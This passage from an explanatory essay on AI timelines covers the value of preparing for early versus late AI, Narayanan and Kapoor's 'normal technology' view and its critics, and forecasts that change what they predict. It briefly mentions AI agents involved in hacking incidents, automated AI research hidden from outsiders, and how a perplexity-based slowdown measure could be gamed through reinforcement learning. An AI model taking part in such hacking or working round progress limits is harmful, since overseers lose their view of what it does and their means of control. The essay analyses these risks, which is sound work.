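The two-project example can include these advantages. Suppose A is worth k instead of 1 if AI arrives between the second year and the tenth, when B would be too late. With equal weight on both forecasts, the chance of this is 89% − 47.5% = 41.5%, so

value of A = 0.415 × k + 0.475

which is more than B's 1.43 if k is above about 2.3. On the slow forecast alone, k would have to be above 6.5. People who agree completely about dates can therefore disagree about which project to choose, because they disagree about how much more useful work is when AI comes early.

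Ord proposes that people specialise, with some preparing for an early arrival and others for a late one. This makes sense because the hundredth person on a problem usually adds less than the first. An individual can then bet on one date without the whole field doing so. thezvi expects much earlier dates than Ord but also favours preparing for both cases, calling a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later.

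### If AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different guide in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, however well it scores on tests. They write that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact" (quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, 2025).

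In a talk of the same name, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Large language models are an invention, and a code editor built on one is an innovation, meaning a useful product. Diffusion begins when individuals use the product to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt to what it makes possible. Narayanan stresses that the gap between models and products is large, and that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. The publisher Tim O'Reilly summarises the conclusion by saying that adoption sets the pace of change, within limits imposed by the economy, infrastructure and people's need to adjust.

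Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, and to rely on resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because its main harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality. According to a legal scholar's review in Jotwell, they also argue that rules written now for a distant superintelligence would miss their target. This objection applies to sweeping laws like the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, but not to laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

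The most serious reply is that AI research doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. AI companies can use a new model before they release it, so AI could automate their research while most businesses are still learning to use an older one. Slow diffusion would then delay the economic benefits but not the danger. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this combination of automated research and slow diffusion especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of what was happening.

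Another reply is that very capable AI could remove obstacles to its own adoption. Evidence from today's systems can't show whether this is right. In one experiment that Sarma and colleagues describe, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, and substantially worse work on tasks outside them. A study of Danish workers found little effect on the labour market through early 2024. Both results are consistent with slow diffusion, but also with the early years of a technology that later transforms the economy, because companies have to reorganise before productivity rises.

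Some critics also find the name "normal technology" misleading, because Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to common confusions and compare their view with *AI 2027*. They planned to finish a book on their view in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. The guide came out before METR's study of Anthropic, which is harder to reconcile with their view than the earlier evidence was.

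People who expect slower change and people who expect faster change still agree on some practical steps. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled military threats. They intend these measures to work whatever course AI takes, without trying to win or slow a race. Both groups can easily support better testing and stronger defences. Limits on developing the most capable models are harder to agree on, because they could prevent a disaster if superintelligence is close but concentrate power in a few companies if it isn't.

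### When forecasts change what they predict

AI forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can affect what they predict. If investors expect AGI soon, they fund more chips and researchers, which may bring it sooner. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular rate. Chip companies came to plan around that rate because any company that fell behind it would lose to competitors, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, a goal that could have the same effect if rivals try to match it.

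Investment in AI is weaker evidence for short timelines than it appears. The biggest spenders are often the companies that predict the earliest dates, and a company may spend heavily only because it fears that a competitor's early forecast is right.

A forecast can also become less likely to come true because people act on it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with it. Forecasts weren't the only reason for these appeals, since AI agents had also been involved in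 several hacking incidents that year. In November, the AI Futures Project moved its SAR forecast to 2027 and called a pause or a substantial slowdown incredibly urgent, hoping that people would prevent the forecast from coming true.

Suppose that an SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if companies do. Suppose also that the chance of a slowdown equals whatever forecast f the group publishes. The true probability is then

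(1 − f) × 0.60 + f × 0.10 = 0.60 − 0.5f

If the group publishes 60%, the true probability falls to 30%. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 40%. Real responses are far less predictable, so forecasters usually do better to publish both conditional numbers, 60% and 10%, and let readers judge the chance of a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues also favour conditional forecasts, because they show officials what difference a decision could make. Conditional forecasts can also be scored more fairly. If companies slow down and no SAR arrives in 2027, that isn't evidence against the 60% forecast, which assumed no slowdown.

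By the end of October, the calls had produced no visible slowdown in METR's data from Anthropic. Companies that want to slow down together also need a shared measure of speed. In late November, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved over time and proposed using it for this purpose, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI's figures cover only pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. If companies agreed to limit progress on this measure alone, they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, and forecasters would see perplexity improve more slowly while the models kept getting more capable.
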